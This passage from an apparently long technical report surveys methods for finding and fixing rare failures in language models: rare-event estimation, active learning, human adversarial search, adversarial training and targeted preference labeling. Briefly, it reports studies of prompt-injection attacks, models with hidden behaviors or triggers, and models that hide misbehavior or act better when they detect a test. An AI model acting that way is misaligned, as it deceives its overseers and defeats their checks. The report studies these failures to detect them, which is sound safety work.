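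*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that needs no unsafe model, because every token comes from the target. The algorithm generates many responses in parallel and pauses at set points to select which ones get more compute.

Suppose the algorithm starts 100 responses, each with a weight of 1%. After 20 tokens, 98 have begun to refuse and 2 have begun to comply. The algorithm sorts them into two bins using the model's internal activations, which partly predict how safe the finished response will be. It then draws 50 responses from each bin, copying some and dropping others, and divides each bin's total weight equally among them. The 50 refusals now have a weight of 1.96% each and the 50 compliant responses 0.04% each. If 5 of the compliant responses end up harmful and none of the refusals do, the estimated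 rate of harmful responses is $5 \times 0.04\% = 0.2\%$. At that rate, directly sampling 100 responses would usually find no harmful ones.

The estimate is correct on average however the algorithm sorts the responses, because the copying never changes a bin's total weight. Poor sorting only makes the estimate noisier. Importance sampling is also correct on average in theory, but it relies on an unsafe model built for one kind of harm. If the developers later change their definition of harm, that model may hardly ever produce responses that the new definition counts as harmful. With the weighted-ensemble method, they can apply the new definition to the responses they already have, and the estimate will still be correct on average.

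The new method can copy a promising beginning only after the target model has produced one, so its estimate may still be zero if harmful responses start with a very unlikely first sentence. The 50 compliant responses in the example each continue one of only two beginnings, so they are less informative than 50 independent responses. Like importance sampling, the version that sorts by activations needs access to the model's internals.

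An unbiased method can therefore still return zero in most runs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared estimators on very small language models, for events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Methods that searched for triggering inputs often found none and returned zero. A method that recombined parts of the model's activations as if they were independent avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's method had less bias and often scored best when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the method that overestimated could score best.

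The choice of estimator depends on the consequences of a mistake. A developer deciding whether to release a model that could cause serious harm may prefer an estimate that errs on the high side, while a developer deciding which of many small faults to fix first needs an estimate with little bias.

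## Failures that give the selection rule no signal

None of the selection rules so far does much to find group C of the invented pool. Its 50 failures are scattered, the target model is confident on all of them, and comparable models fail on them too. Group C illustrates the strongest argument against using active learning to look for blind spots:

1. A selection rule can find failures faster than random choice only if its score is related to failure.
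2. Some failures leave every score that the developers can compute unchanged.
3. On those failures, the rule does no better than random choice, and it does worse if it spends the label budget elsewhere.

The first premise follows from the definition of lift. For any group of failures $F$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\text{lift} = \frac{P(F \mid \text{selected})}{P(F)} = \frac{P(\text{selected} \mid F)}{P(\text{selected})}.$$

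The lift is above 1 only if the rule selects inputs in $F$ more often than it selects inputs in general. The label budget fixes the average chance of selection, so a rule that raises the chance for some inputs has to lower it for others. Uncertainty sampling raises it for group A and lowers it to zero for group C. If the developers label 500 of the 5,000 least certain prompts, they cannot find a group C failure, while 500 prompts chosen at random have a 22% chance of including one.

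Random selection is slow too. It needs about 6,000 labels for a 95% chance of finding at least one failure in group C, since $0.9995^{6000} \approx 0.05$. At the lawyers' rate of roughly $16 a judgment, the developers would spend about $96,000 to find, on average, three of the 50 failures. Group C is only 0.05% of the pool, but a service that received 10 million similar prompts a day would produce about 5,000 such failures.

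### Do some failures leave every score unchanged?

Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* notes that a model's confidence correlates with its performance. That is a good reason to have people check only the cases where the model is uncertain, but then nobody checks the errors it makes confidently.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied such errors in language models. They asked science and trivia questions, took each model's most likely answer, and then sampled 15 more. They counted a wrong answer as a self-consistent error if all the samples had the same meaning. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common.

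The table shows how well five measures separated each kind of error from correct answers. The ranges cover four models and both sets of questions.

| Measure | AUC for errors that vary | AUC for self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| The model's own rating of whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
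| Probe of the model's activations | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| That probe plus a probe of a second model's activations | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

As in Liu's tests, semantic entropy didn't help when the answers never varied. The probes did better, separating many self-consistent errors from correct answers even when Tan and colleagues trained them on one set of questions and tested them on the other. Reading a second model's activations helped further, probably because these errors often differ between models. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

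So the premise holds for semantic entropy but not for every score. The probes in the fourth row had an average AUC of 0.75. If a probe did that well on group C, and the developers drew 500 labels from its 5,000 top-ranked prompts, their chance of finding at least one group C failure would rise from 22% to about 71%. (This uses the same bell-curve assumption as the earlier calculations for entropy.)

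That is a large improvement, but the evidence comes from wrong answers to factual questions. A model's activations may not indicate misbehavior that its training rewarded as correct. Developers also need to choose a score, and they can't compare scores on group C without some labeled examples from it. The premise can therefore be true in practice even when a useful score exists.

### Inputs missing from the pool

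No selection rule can find a failure on an input outside the pool, even if the developers label the whole pool. A pool of short chat prompts, for example, contains no tasks that take an agent several days. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) warns that some of the harder failures may appear only during such tasks.

Writing new inputs can help. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as opposing AI regulation, and not to admit it when asked. When an AI agent investigated the models with various tools, the most effective tools had other models write diverse prompts. But written prompts can miss whole kinds of input, just as a pool can. For instance, a model with a hidden trigger misbehaves only when its input contains some rare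 feature, so neither selecting nor generating inputs will expose the misbehavior until an input contains that feature.

### Paying people to find confident mistakes

People can use their own knowledge of where a model is likely to fail to look for its confident mistakes. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011) tried this with two classifiers meant to keep advertisements away from hate speech and adult content. Hate speech makes up less than 0.1% of web pages. If a classifier correctly labels 95% of the pages in each class, a person would have to inspect about 20,000 random pages to find one page of hate speech that the classifier had labeled harmless.

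Attenberg and colleagues instead paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to submit pages that the classifier would get wrong. Workers saw the classifier's output immediately, and trusted judges later checked the page. A worker earned about a cent for taking part and up to 50 cents for finding a classifier error, with the most paid for errors made with full confidence.

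The design took several attempts. In the first version, workers waited up to a few hours for a result and could not tell whether they were doing well. In the next, they mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because those were easier to find. Some submitted random pages and always claimed that the classifier was wrong. The researchers then created a separate task for finding offensive pages that the classifier had labeled harmless.

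In the final version, the classifier had misclassified 27% of the pages that workers submitted for hate speech and 25% of those for adult content. The usual check, a random sample spread evenly across confidence levels, found errors in 9% and 16% of pages, respectively. About a quarter of the errors the workers found were offensive pages that the classifier had rated harmless with 100% confidence.

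These percentages fairly measure how many errors each checked page yields, but they understate the total human effort because they leave out the time workers spent on pages they decided not to submit. They also don't measure how often the classifiers fail on ordinary pages.

When Attenberg and colleagues trained a new classifier on some of the workers' finds, it classified the others fairly well, which suggests that the original classifiers had systematic gaps. Training on pages from the usual check helped little in classifying the workers' finds, and training on the finds helped little in classifying those pages. The two methods therefore seem to find different kinds of error, so a developer has reason to use both.

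*A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* (2019) describes a later method that gives workers more guidance. An algorithm learns simple rules that approximate how the model reaches its confident predictions, and workers try to find an example that contradicts a rule.

Human searchers could find group B if one of them thought to ask about the rare topic. They could also find failures that every model in a committee shares, as long as they do not make the same mistake themselves. But finding one of group C's scattered failures would give them little idea where to look for the next.

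### Searching the confident predictions by region

Lakkaraju and colleagues automated the choice of which inputs to check, so people only had to label them. Their algorithm first takes the inputs on which the model is confident, groups those with similar features and confidence, and gives each group a short, readable description.

Next, a bandit algorithm divides the label budget among the groups. It labels one random input from each group, then picks groups with a rule much like ProEval's rule for choosing topics.

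A group can run out of failures as labels accumulate, so the algorithm gives older results less weight. A result from when a group had 100 unlabeled inputs counts half as much once only 50 remain.

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on film reviews, subjective and objective sentences, Amazon reviews, and photographs of cats and dogs. They allowed labels for 20% of the confident predictions. On all four datasets, the method came closer to the reward of an ideal search than random selection did. It also beat labeling the least certain of these predictions and labeling the inputs least like the training data. In the photographs, it often chose groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs, which were missing from the training data, and seldom chose white cats, which the training data included.

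The method assumes that failures are concentrated in certain regions and that the available features distinguish those regions. Lakkaraju and colleagues state both assumptions, and write that without informative features no learning algorithm would do better than blind search. In three of their four experiments, they satisfied the first assumption by design, by removing whole subgroups from the training data. The Amazon test was more natural, with a model trained on electronics reviews and tested on book reviews.

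In the invented pool, group B fits both assumptions and group C fits neither. The budget was also large. Labeling 20% of the 95,000 more confident prompts would take 19,000 labels, enough for even random selection to find about 10 failures from each group.

### Training on the failures that a search finds

The failures found by a deliberate search become alignment data once someone has labeled them. In adversarial training, developers look for inputs on which a model fails, train the model on them, and repeat the search on the new version. The benefit depends on whether the training also fixes failures that the search did not find.

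Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at the nonprofit Redwood Research tested this in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022). Their classifier read a short passage from a story and had to reject any next sentence in which a character was injured. Contractors looked for injuries that the classifier missed, first by hand and later with software that helped them rewrite examples. The researchers also had a language model reword some of the examples the contractors found, and retrained the classifier after each round.

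| Test | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure, with the software | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure, by hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in a random sample containing 2,447 | 2 | 2 |

The classifier became harder to fool, including for contractors working without the software, but the random sample showed no improvement. With only two misses, that test could hardly have detected even a halving of the failure rate. To keep misses this low, the classifier also rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences.

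Later that year, Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* said that the original announcement had been too positive. Adversarial training had not reduced the failure rate on random examples, and a researcher needed only about 40 minutes to find a blatant injury that the classifier accepted. Redwood Research suspects that much of the apparent gain came from the classifier learning to recognize the style of the contractors' examples.

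The contractors' instructions may have contributed to the weak result. Contractors had to push the classifier's score as low as possible while still describing an injury, and they mostly produced borderline cases in which the injury was indirect or ambiguous. The payment scheme in *Beat the Machine* has a similar weakness, because it pays people according to how confident the model was in its mistake rather than how serious the mistake was. Redwood Research suggests rewarding contractors for more blatant failures and retraining the classifier much more often, so that contractors can't keep using the same approach.

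The classifier was also small and did not learn its training examples well. At an ordinary cutoff of 0.5, it classified more than 99% of the contractors' held-out rewrites as harmless, although most contained injuries. The project is therefore weak evidence about what adversarial training could do for a more capable model.

### Larger searches and broader gains

OpenAI has since run the loop on a much larger scale. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained one model to find failures while other models learned to resist it. Most of the work concerned prompt injection, in which text from an outside source, such as a web page or an email, diverts a model from its user's request. OpenAI then used the resulting attacks to train GPT-5.6.

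To test generalization, Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks and evaluated it on the stronger half. They also held out one dataset from each area of use and the whole area of agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of the attacks in each test and 89% in the best one. In a separate exercise with unfamiliar scenarios, fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded.

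The attacking model, GPT-Red, also supplied training data for GPT-5.6, so GPT-5.6's success in that exercise could partly reflect familiarity with one attacker. A collection of attacks written by people provides a more independent check, and GPT-5.6 resisted all of them after the researchers corrected one grading error. Still, Wallace and colleagues describe robustness as "far from solved," and attacks succeed nearly half the time in the hardest tests.

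They also found that an attacking model trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training it against many defenders favored attacks aimed at each one's particular weaknesses.

Chen and colleagues found a similar benefit from variety across ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattery and invented facts. They had AI agents develop training methods that improved a small model's scores on three to five benchmarks for each failure. The leading method for every failure also improved the score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. When the agents optimized for only one benchmark, the gains did not generalize. In audits by the Petri agent, models trained with the methods chosen for further testing scored better than the untrained models for almost every kind of failure and length of conversation. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

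A developer who finds a blind spot should therefore collect several kinds of examples before training on it. Once the failure is well understood, training may need little data. In an early test, an AI agent used about 2,400 examples to train an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 against all ten failures. The trained model scored 65% in Petri's audits, compared with 72% for the released model, though those audits covered only the ten failures.

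None of this solves the problem of group C. GPT-Red learned from attacks that a program or an AI judge could recognize as successful, and Chen and colleagues' agents started from failures that already had benchmarks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an unknown or rare failure gives their agents nothing to optimize against, and they propose training a model to forecast such failures from the target's training setup and earlier models' failures.

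*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a similar approach that predicts failures from the training data before training begins. This could provide a signal even when the finished model's confidence does not. For example, if the training data showed only black dogs, that would suggest the model might fail on white ones.

The same paper warns that repeated safety training on discovered failures can overfit to the tests that revealed them, and may even teach a model to hide misbehavior. A model that detects signs of a test may also behave better than it would in ordinary use. This concern is growing because, as *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports, several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Developers who train on the failures they find therefore need other tests that they did not use in the search or the training,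 including a random sample large enough to show whether the failure rate has fallen.

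## What targeted labels save compared with random ones

Training on the failures that a search finds can improve a model, but so can training on labels from randomly chosen examples, which require no search. When the aim is a better model, the search is worthwhile only if it costs less than the extra labels that random selection would need to bring the same improvement.

For reward models, the savings have varied. BAL-PM needed about a third fewer labels than random selection on Reddit posts, while several committees of reward models saved no labels. Newer studies train the language model itself on the selected labels, mostly with direct preference optimization (DPO).

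### How DPO learns from a pair

DPO compares the model in training with a frozen copy from before training. For a prompt $x$ with preferred response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$, it computes a margin and a loss:

$$m = \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right), \qquad \text{loss} = -\log\sigma(m)$$

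Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to a response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen copy's probability, and $\beta$ is a scaling constant. The loss falls as training makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, making the preferred response 20 times as likely and the rejected one one-twentieth as likely gives a margin of 0.6 and reduces the loss from 0.69 to 0.44.

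Each pair's influence on the next update is proportional to the weight $\sigma(-m)$, where $m is the pair's margin. At the start the two models are identical, so every pair has a margin of 0 and a weight of 0.5. If the model later favors the preferred response by a margin of 4, the weight falls to 0.018. If it favors the rejected response by 4, the weight rises to 0.98. So when the model already strongly prefers one response, the pair changes the model much only if that preference is wrong.

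In online DPO, the model writes new responses in every round, so the labels always concern its current behavior.

### Random selection in online DPO

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared targeted and random selection in online DPO. They trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters to be more harmless, more helpful or better at following instructions. Their targeted rule kept the prompts with the highest entropy, then chose the response pairs with the largest margin, in either direction, according to the model in training. Random selection had the same label budget.

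Random selection produced a higher average win rate than targeted selection in 17 of 27 combinations of task, model and judge, including all six with a GPT-5 model as the judge. The win rate is how often an AI judge preferred the trained model's response to the starting model's. The judges also supplied the labels, and they ranged from DeBERTa, a weak reward model, to GPT-5. With GPT-5 as the judge, Qwen2.5-7B won 54.7% of comparisons after training on random pairs and 49.0% after training on targeted ones.

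Targeting also took 20.2 times as long as random selection. One cycle of selecting pairs and training on them took 181 seconds on an H200 GPU, compared with 9 seconds for random selection.

Targeting's best result was that Gemma-2B collapsed less often in the harmlessness tests. With random selection, its average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks fell by 9.6 points with the reward model Beaver as the judge and by 12.4 points with DeBERTa. With targeted selection, accuracy changed by less than half a point. But each average covers only three runs, and a 28-point drop in a single run would produce about the same spread as the Beaver results.

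Targeted selection did not reliably prevent collapses either. When Llama-3.2-3B learned to follow instructions with DeBERTa as the judge, targeted selection reduced benchmark accuracy by 9.4 points on average, while random selection raised it by 1.1 points.

A win rate can be very misleading. As Gemma-2B trained against Beaver, its responses to 16 test prompts became shorter until all 16 were empty, yet its win rate rose above 70%.

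The main limitation is that Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule. It had no term for coverage, and it favored large margins, whereas the near-tie argument for uncertainty sampling is a reason to choose small ones. The prompts came from two public datasets, and larger models may behave differently.

### Pairs with a clear difference in quality

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) got much better results from targeting. For each prompt, 30 open-weight models from 12 families wrote a response. An ensemble of small reward models estimated each response's quality, with upper and lower bounds, and a selection rule used these estimates to pick two responses. A large AI judge then chose the better one, and the ensemble learned from that choice before the next batch.

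Two of the rules pick pairs of responses that could differ widely in quality. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest gap between one response's upper bound and the other's lower bound. Suppose response A has an estimated quality of 3, give or take 1, B has 1, give or take 0.5, and C has 1.5, give or take 2. The largest possible gap between A and B is $4 - 0.5 = 3.5$, and between A and C it is $4 - (-0.5) = 4.5$. DeltaUCB picks A and C because C could be worse than B. DRTS draws a random value within each response's bounds and picks the response with the highest value, then draws again and picks the response with the lowest.

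The table shows the results of training an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO on about 60,000 pairs from each rule. The judge's quality scores run from 1 to 5. The gains are in percentage points. The language model's gain is averaged over four benchmarks, and the gain for a separate reward model is measured on RewardBench 2.

| How the rule chose the pair | Quality of better response | Quality of worse response | Language model's gain | Reward model's gain |
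|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.52 | 3.56 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Greatest uncertainty (InfoMax) | 3.67 | 3.16 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two probable best responses (DTS) | 4.86 | 4.58 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Probable best and worst (DRTS) | 4.75 | 1.97 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Largest possible gap (DeltaUCB) | 4.71 | 2.11 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Always a large and a small Qwen model (DeltaQwen) | 4.55 | 2.92 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

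Choosing pairs by uncertainty alone was worse than random selection for training the language model. However, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB worked better than 60,000 random ones. The saving was smaller for the reward model, which needed about 40,000 targeted pairs to match a full set chosen without active learning.

Melikidze and colleagues attribute the difference to clearer training examples. When one response is much better than the other, the judge's verdict is less noisy and the contrast is easier to learn from. But a developer may not need labels to get such a contrast. DeltaQwen pairs a response from a model with 32 billion parameters with one from a model with 0.6 billion, and assumes the larger model's response is better without labeling the pair. DPO training on these pairs gave the largest gain, but a reward model trained on them performed poorly.

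The advantage over random selection also depends heavily on the training method. The table shows the average benchmark gains with DPO and two alternatives, IPO and SimPO, which also learn directly from preference pairs.

| Training method | Random | DRTS | DeltaUCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 4.6 | 12.7 | 12.0 |
| IPO | 12.3 | 15.8 | 12.6 |
| SimPO | 16.6 | 18.1 | 17.5 |

With all the randomly selected pairs, switching from DPO to SimPO helped more than switching from random selection to targeted selection with DRTS. Under SimPO, DRTS was only 1.5 points better than random selection, about as much as SimPO's results varied between repeated runs. DRTS still reached its best performance with far fewer pairs, so targeting can save labels even when it hardly improves the final model.

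The main reported gains may also be slightly too high, because the researchers tried 12 combinations of settings for each active rule and kept the one with the best benchmark results. Over five runs, the average gain was 11.4 points for DRTS and 10.1 for DeltaUCB. Both are still more than twice the gain from random selection, but a developer who had to buy new labels for each combination would lose the saving.

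### Choosing pairs by their effect on the model

Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, select pairs by how each label would change the model. For each pair they compute a gradient $g$, which is the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to change the difference in reward between the two responses. The score is

$$\sqrt{g^\top V^{-1} g},$$

where $V$ adds up the gradients of the pairs chosen so far and is large in directions they have already covered. If $V$ is 100 in one direction and 1 in another, gradients of length 1 in those directions score 0.1 and 1. The rule updates $V$ after every pick, so it avoids near-duplicates within a batch.

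In each round, the algorithm selected 50 of about 3,000 pairs. On summaries of Reddit posts and long answers to questions, models trained on the selected pairs generally received higher average rewards than those trained on random pairs. The advantage was sometimes small, and in one Llama-2 comparison it had almost disappeared by the last round. The same reward model, trained on human preferences, supplied the labels and scored the results, so the experiment does not show how well the method would work when people disagree.

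Lin and colleagues also tested a version of the large-margin rule that Oh and colleagues used. It did well on Gemma-2B but did worse than random selection on Llama-2-7B. Their explanation is that early in training, the model often ranks large-margin pairs wrongly, so labeling them corrects serious mistakes. Later it ranks most of them correctly and learns little from the labels. This fits the DPO update, which gives more weight to pairs the model ranks wrongly.

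Another test used two versions of Gemma-2B that had been fine-tuned on different data. Both were then trained on each of three sets of preference pairs, and the set that gave one version its highest win rate gave the other its lowest. Labels chosen for one model may therefore work poorly for its successor, while a random sample isn't chosen to suit any one model.

### How much of the gain comes from selection?

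When a method combines targeting with other improvements, its total gain may overstate the benefit of targeting. *COACT* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) makes it possible to separate that benefit from the rest of the gain. Its method, CoAct, has the model answer each math or science question eight times, then treats the most common answer as preferred and the least common as rejected. In each of four rounds, GPT-5 checks 300 of these pairs, using the correct answer as a reference. Many of the remaining consistent pairs go into training unchecked, along with new questions that the model writes.

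The table gives the accuracy of Llama3-8B after 1,200 checked pairs. The third column leaves out the unchecked pairs and the new questions.

| Test | Before training | Random selection | CoAct's selection only | Full CoAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 23.5% | 34.6% | 36.4% | 43.6% |
| MATH (competition math) | 4.6% | 12.1% | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| WebInstruct (physics) | 7.7% | 9.6% | 13.5% | 16.0% |

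Selection accounts for about 2 of the 9 points by which CoAct beat random selection on GSM8K, about 4 of the 6 points on WebInstruct, and none of the gain on MATH. The rest of the gain comes from data that nobody checked.

To find consistent mistakes, CoAct took questions that usually got the same answer and picked those whose internal activations were least like those of questions the model had solved correctly. On GSM8K, 83% of the selected answers were wrong, compared with 70% when the rule picked the least consistent answers in the same group. However, the best cutoffs for "consistent" were only four or five matching answers out of eight. Many of these mistakes were therefore made with much less confidence than those in group C of the invented pool.

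### Why the studies disagree

The most important difference is probably the variety of the responses. Oh and colleagues chose among responses from a single model, which tend to be of similar quality. Melikidze and colleagues chose among responses from 30 models, from 0.5 to 671 billion parameters. DRTS looks for large differences in quality, so it needs a pool that contains them. When Melikidze and colleagues restricted the pool to the 15 largest models, the gain from DRTS fell from 11.2 points to 1.7. With the five largest and five smallest models, the gain was 9.0 points.

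Both studies favored large gaps between responses but measured them differently. Oh's rule used the margin of the model being trained, so a large gap meant the model already strongly preferred one response. In ActiveUltraFeedback, a separate reward model predicted the gap. The model being trained might not yet have learned the difference, so a label that is easy for the judge can still be useful to the model.

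The selection rule also makes less difference when a model is already good at the task, because the model has less room to improve. In CoAct's tests on GSM8K, the final scores of five methods were 9.0 points apart for Llama3-8B, which started at 24% accuracy, but only 1.3 points apart for Qwen3-4B, which started at 88%.

These explanations fit the results, but no experiment changed only one factor at a time. Running Oh's online test with DRTS, or Oh's rule on the varied pool, would give direct evidence.

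### Average scores hide rare failures

None of these four studies measured whether targeted training fixed a rare failure. They reported win rates, benchmark accuracy or average rewards, which can improve while the failure remains.

If training fixed all 50 group B failures in the invented pool and changed nothing else, the overall failure rate would fall from 1.00% to 0.95%. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of less than 0.8 points in their benchmark average as noise, so by that standard a 0.05-point change would count as noise. Lin and colleagues evaluated models on 100 prompts per task. A random sample of that size from the pool would have only about a 5% chance of including a group B failure.

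Targeted labels might fix a blind spot without raising the average score, so targeting would appear to have failed in a study that reports only averages. Evidence against using targeted labels to improve general quality is therefore weak evidence against using them to fix rare misbehavior.

### Safety classifiers for advertisements

Safety classifiers offer better evidence because the harmful cases they are meant to detect are rare. OpenAI used active learning to find such cases for its 2022 moderation system, combining random samples with text that the classifier rated as harmful or was uncertain about.

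Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, describe a newer version at Google to detect unsafe advertisements. According to joejoe1313 (2025), in a summary with the same title, Google replaced about 100,000 crowdsourced labels with 250 to 450 expert labels, collected over five or six rounds near the model's decision boundary. Agreement between a 3.25-billion-parameter model and experts then rose by 55% to 65%.

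That is roughly a 220- to 400-fold reduction. The "10,000x" in the title refers to the largest reduction in Google's production systems, not to this experiment.

The experiment changed both the annotators and the selection rule, so some of the improvement may come from better labels. A fair test of targeting would compare it with 450 expert labels on randomly chosen ads. Kocpc, a technology site, reports that about 95% of the crowdsourced labels marked ads as harmless. At that rate, 450 random ads would include only about 22 harmful ones, so targeting probably helped, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

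A second Google project did measure a rare failure in live use. In *Enhancing User Safety*, Kumar, Xi and colleagues (2026) studied ads that are offensive only next to a particular search, such as an ad for a "night out dress" after a search for a dress for an 8-year-old's graduation. These pairs of ads and searches are so rare that random labeling gives a classifier few examples to learn from.

The researchers started with ads that people had labeled offensive and linked them to other ads with similar images or landing pages. An algorithm spread the "offensive" label along these links by scoring each ad, and the researchers took borderline search-and-ad pairs from the ads that scored high enough. People labeled several thousand of these pairs to help train a large Gemini model, which then labeled millions more for a small, fast classifier.

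In a live test, the new classifier reduced the number of offensive pairs shown by more than 80% without rejecting more harmless ones. That is strong evidence that the whole system works, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of targeting. The old classifier was also smaller and learned only from human labels, so the large model and its extra labels may explain much of the improvement.

Another Gemini model judged the live test, and it could share errors with the one that supplied the labels. Kumar and colleagues gave the judge a different architecture to reduce this risk, and when it disagreed with human specialists, a panel of policy experts sided with the judge more often than with the specialists. The search also started from known offensive ads, so it may have missed kinds of offense unlike any of them.

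### When targeting pays for itself

Let $n_R$ be the number of random labels that would reach some level of performance, $n_T$ the number of targeted labels that would reach the same level, and $S$ the extra cost of selection. If every label costs $c$, targeting saves money when

$$c\,(n_R - n_T) > S, \qquad \text{or} \qquad c > \frac{S}{n_R - n_T}.$$

In ActiveUltraFeedback, generating 30 responses to each of about 60,000 prompts took 600 GPU-hours, and running the selection rule took 32. Random selection needs only two responses per prompt, so at that rate 60,000 random pairs would take about 40 GPU-hours. Producing 10,000 targeted pairs would take about 105 GPU-hours, roughly 100 for generation and 5 for selection. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, the extra 65 hours would cost about $196.

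Targeting saves 50,000 labels here, so it breaks even when a label costs about 0.4 cents. The table applies this to three label prices from earlier in the report: those for the AI judge and the crowdworkers in the TikTok study, and for the lawyers who graded legal work. Its last column adds an assumed $10,000 for an engineer's time to build and test the system.

| Who labels | Price per label | Saved on labels | Net saving after computing | Net saving after computing and staff time |
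|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge | 0.1 cents | $50 | −$146 | −$10,146 |
| Crowdworker | 8.3 cents | $4,150 | $3,954 | −$6,046 |
| Expert | $16 | $800,000 | $799,804 | $789,804 |

When an AI judge is cheap, labeling six times as many random pairs costs less than carefully choosing a smaller set. The judge in ActiveUltraFeedback cost about 0.2 cents per pair at the same GPU price, so by this estimate 10,000 targeted pairs took more computing than 60,000 random ones. The estimate leaves out the training time that a smaller dataset saves, and including it could reverse the result.

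For expert labels, the saving can easily exceed the cost of selection, but few projects would buy 60,000 of them. Suppose a developer buys 500 targeted labels at $16 each. If these replace 3,000 random ones, as a sixfold saving implies, the developer saves $40,000. If they replace only 750, as a one-third saving implies, the $4,000 saved would not cover the cost of the engineer. If they replace only 500, as Oh's results suggest for that selection rule, the developer saves nothing on labels at any price and cannot recover the cost of selection.

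The 20-fold slowdown that Oh and colleagues measured adds little to the cost of targeting. The extra 172 seconds per cycle cost about 14 cents at $3 per GPU-hour, which would add less than 1% even if a cycle used only one $16 label. Their result counts against targeting mainly because the targeted labels did not produce better models.

When random and targeted labels have different prices, $c_R$ and $c_T$, the condition becomes $n_R c_R - n_T c_T > S$. For Google's first ad project, 100,000 crowdsourced labels at 8.3 cents each would cost $8,300, and 450 expert labels at $16 each would cost $7,200. These prices come from other tasks, not Google's, but they show that using 220 times fewer labels need not save much money. Google's gain may have been mostly in quality. A small set is also quicker to replace when a policy changes, and Kocpc notes that policy changes can force developers to retrain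 the model completely.

Targeted labels lose some of their advantage when random labels can be reused across models. Suppose targeting cuts the labels needed per model to one-sixth. If a developer needs a new targeted set for each of six models but could use one random dataset for all of them, both approaches take the same number of labels. This is less of a problem for a rule like DeltaUCB, which chooses its pairs without using the model being trained.

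### What cheap AI labels change

If AI labels are accurate enough, developers can often replace targeting with volume. Xu, Parmar and colleagues prove a result that shows how much accuracy is enough under simple assumptions. Suppose $N_o$ labels are all correct, and another $N_{ai}$ AI labels are wrong at random with probability $\varepsilon$, which must be below one half. Adding the AI labels reduces the trained model's shortfall from the best possible performance by a factor of at least

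$$\sqrt{1+\frac{N_{ai}(1-2\varepsilon)^2}{N_o}}.$$

Each AI label therefore counts as $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ of a correct one. With an error rate $\varepsilon$ of 20%, that is 0.36, so adding 3,000 AI labels to 300 correct ones more than halves the shortfall. At a tenth of a cent per label, the equivalent of one correct label costs about 0.3 cents, far less than $16.

The result depends on the errors being random. The AI annotator in the TikTok study consistently erred in one direction on border control, so more of its labels would have taught a classifier the same mistake. Expert labels are therefore most valuable where an AI judge makes systematic errors.

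Cheap labels from the AI judge can also direct a search for failures. Labeling all 100,000 prompts in the invented pool would cost $100 at a tenth of a cent each, plus the computing needed to generate the responses. Suppose the judge catches every failure in groups A and B, misses group C, and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable responses. It would flag 1,940 prompts, of which 950 are real failures. If experts checked 500 of these at random, they would find about 245 failures, including about 13 from group B. Uncertainty sampling found 90 with the same number of expert labels, and none from group B. Even if the judge caught only half of the failures in groups A and B, the experts would find about 162.

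In this example, the AI judge has replaced the selection rule, and the scarce expert labels are still targeted, though group C stays hidden.

AI labels also become expensive at scale. The ad system that Kumar and colleagues describe handles about 100 billion search-and-ad pairs a day, so labeling all of them at a tenth of a cent each would cost about $100 million a day. To reduce the cost of reviewing ads, Fuxman, Chia and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation*, removed duplicates, grouped similar ads, had a language model review one ad from each group, and applied its decision to the rest. This makes the AI labels affordable, but it relies on similar ads deserving the same decision, so a harmful ad in a mostly harmless group can escape review.
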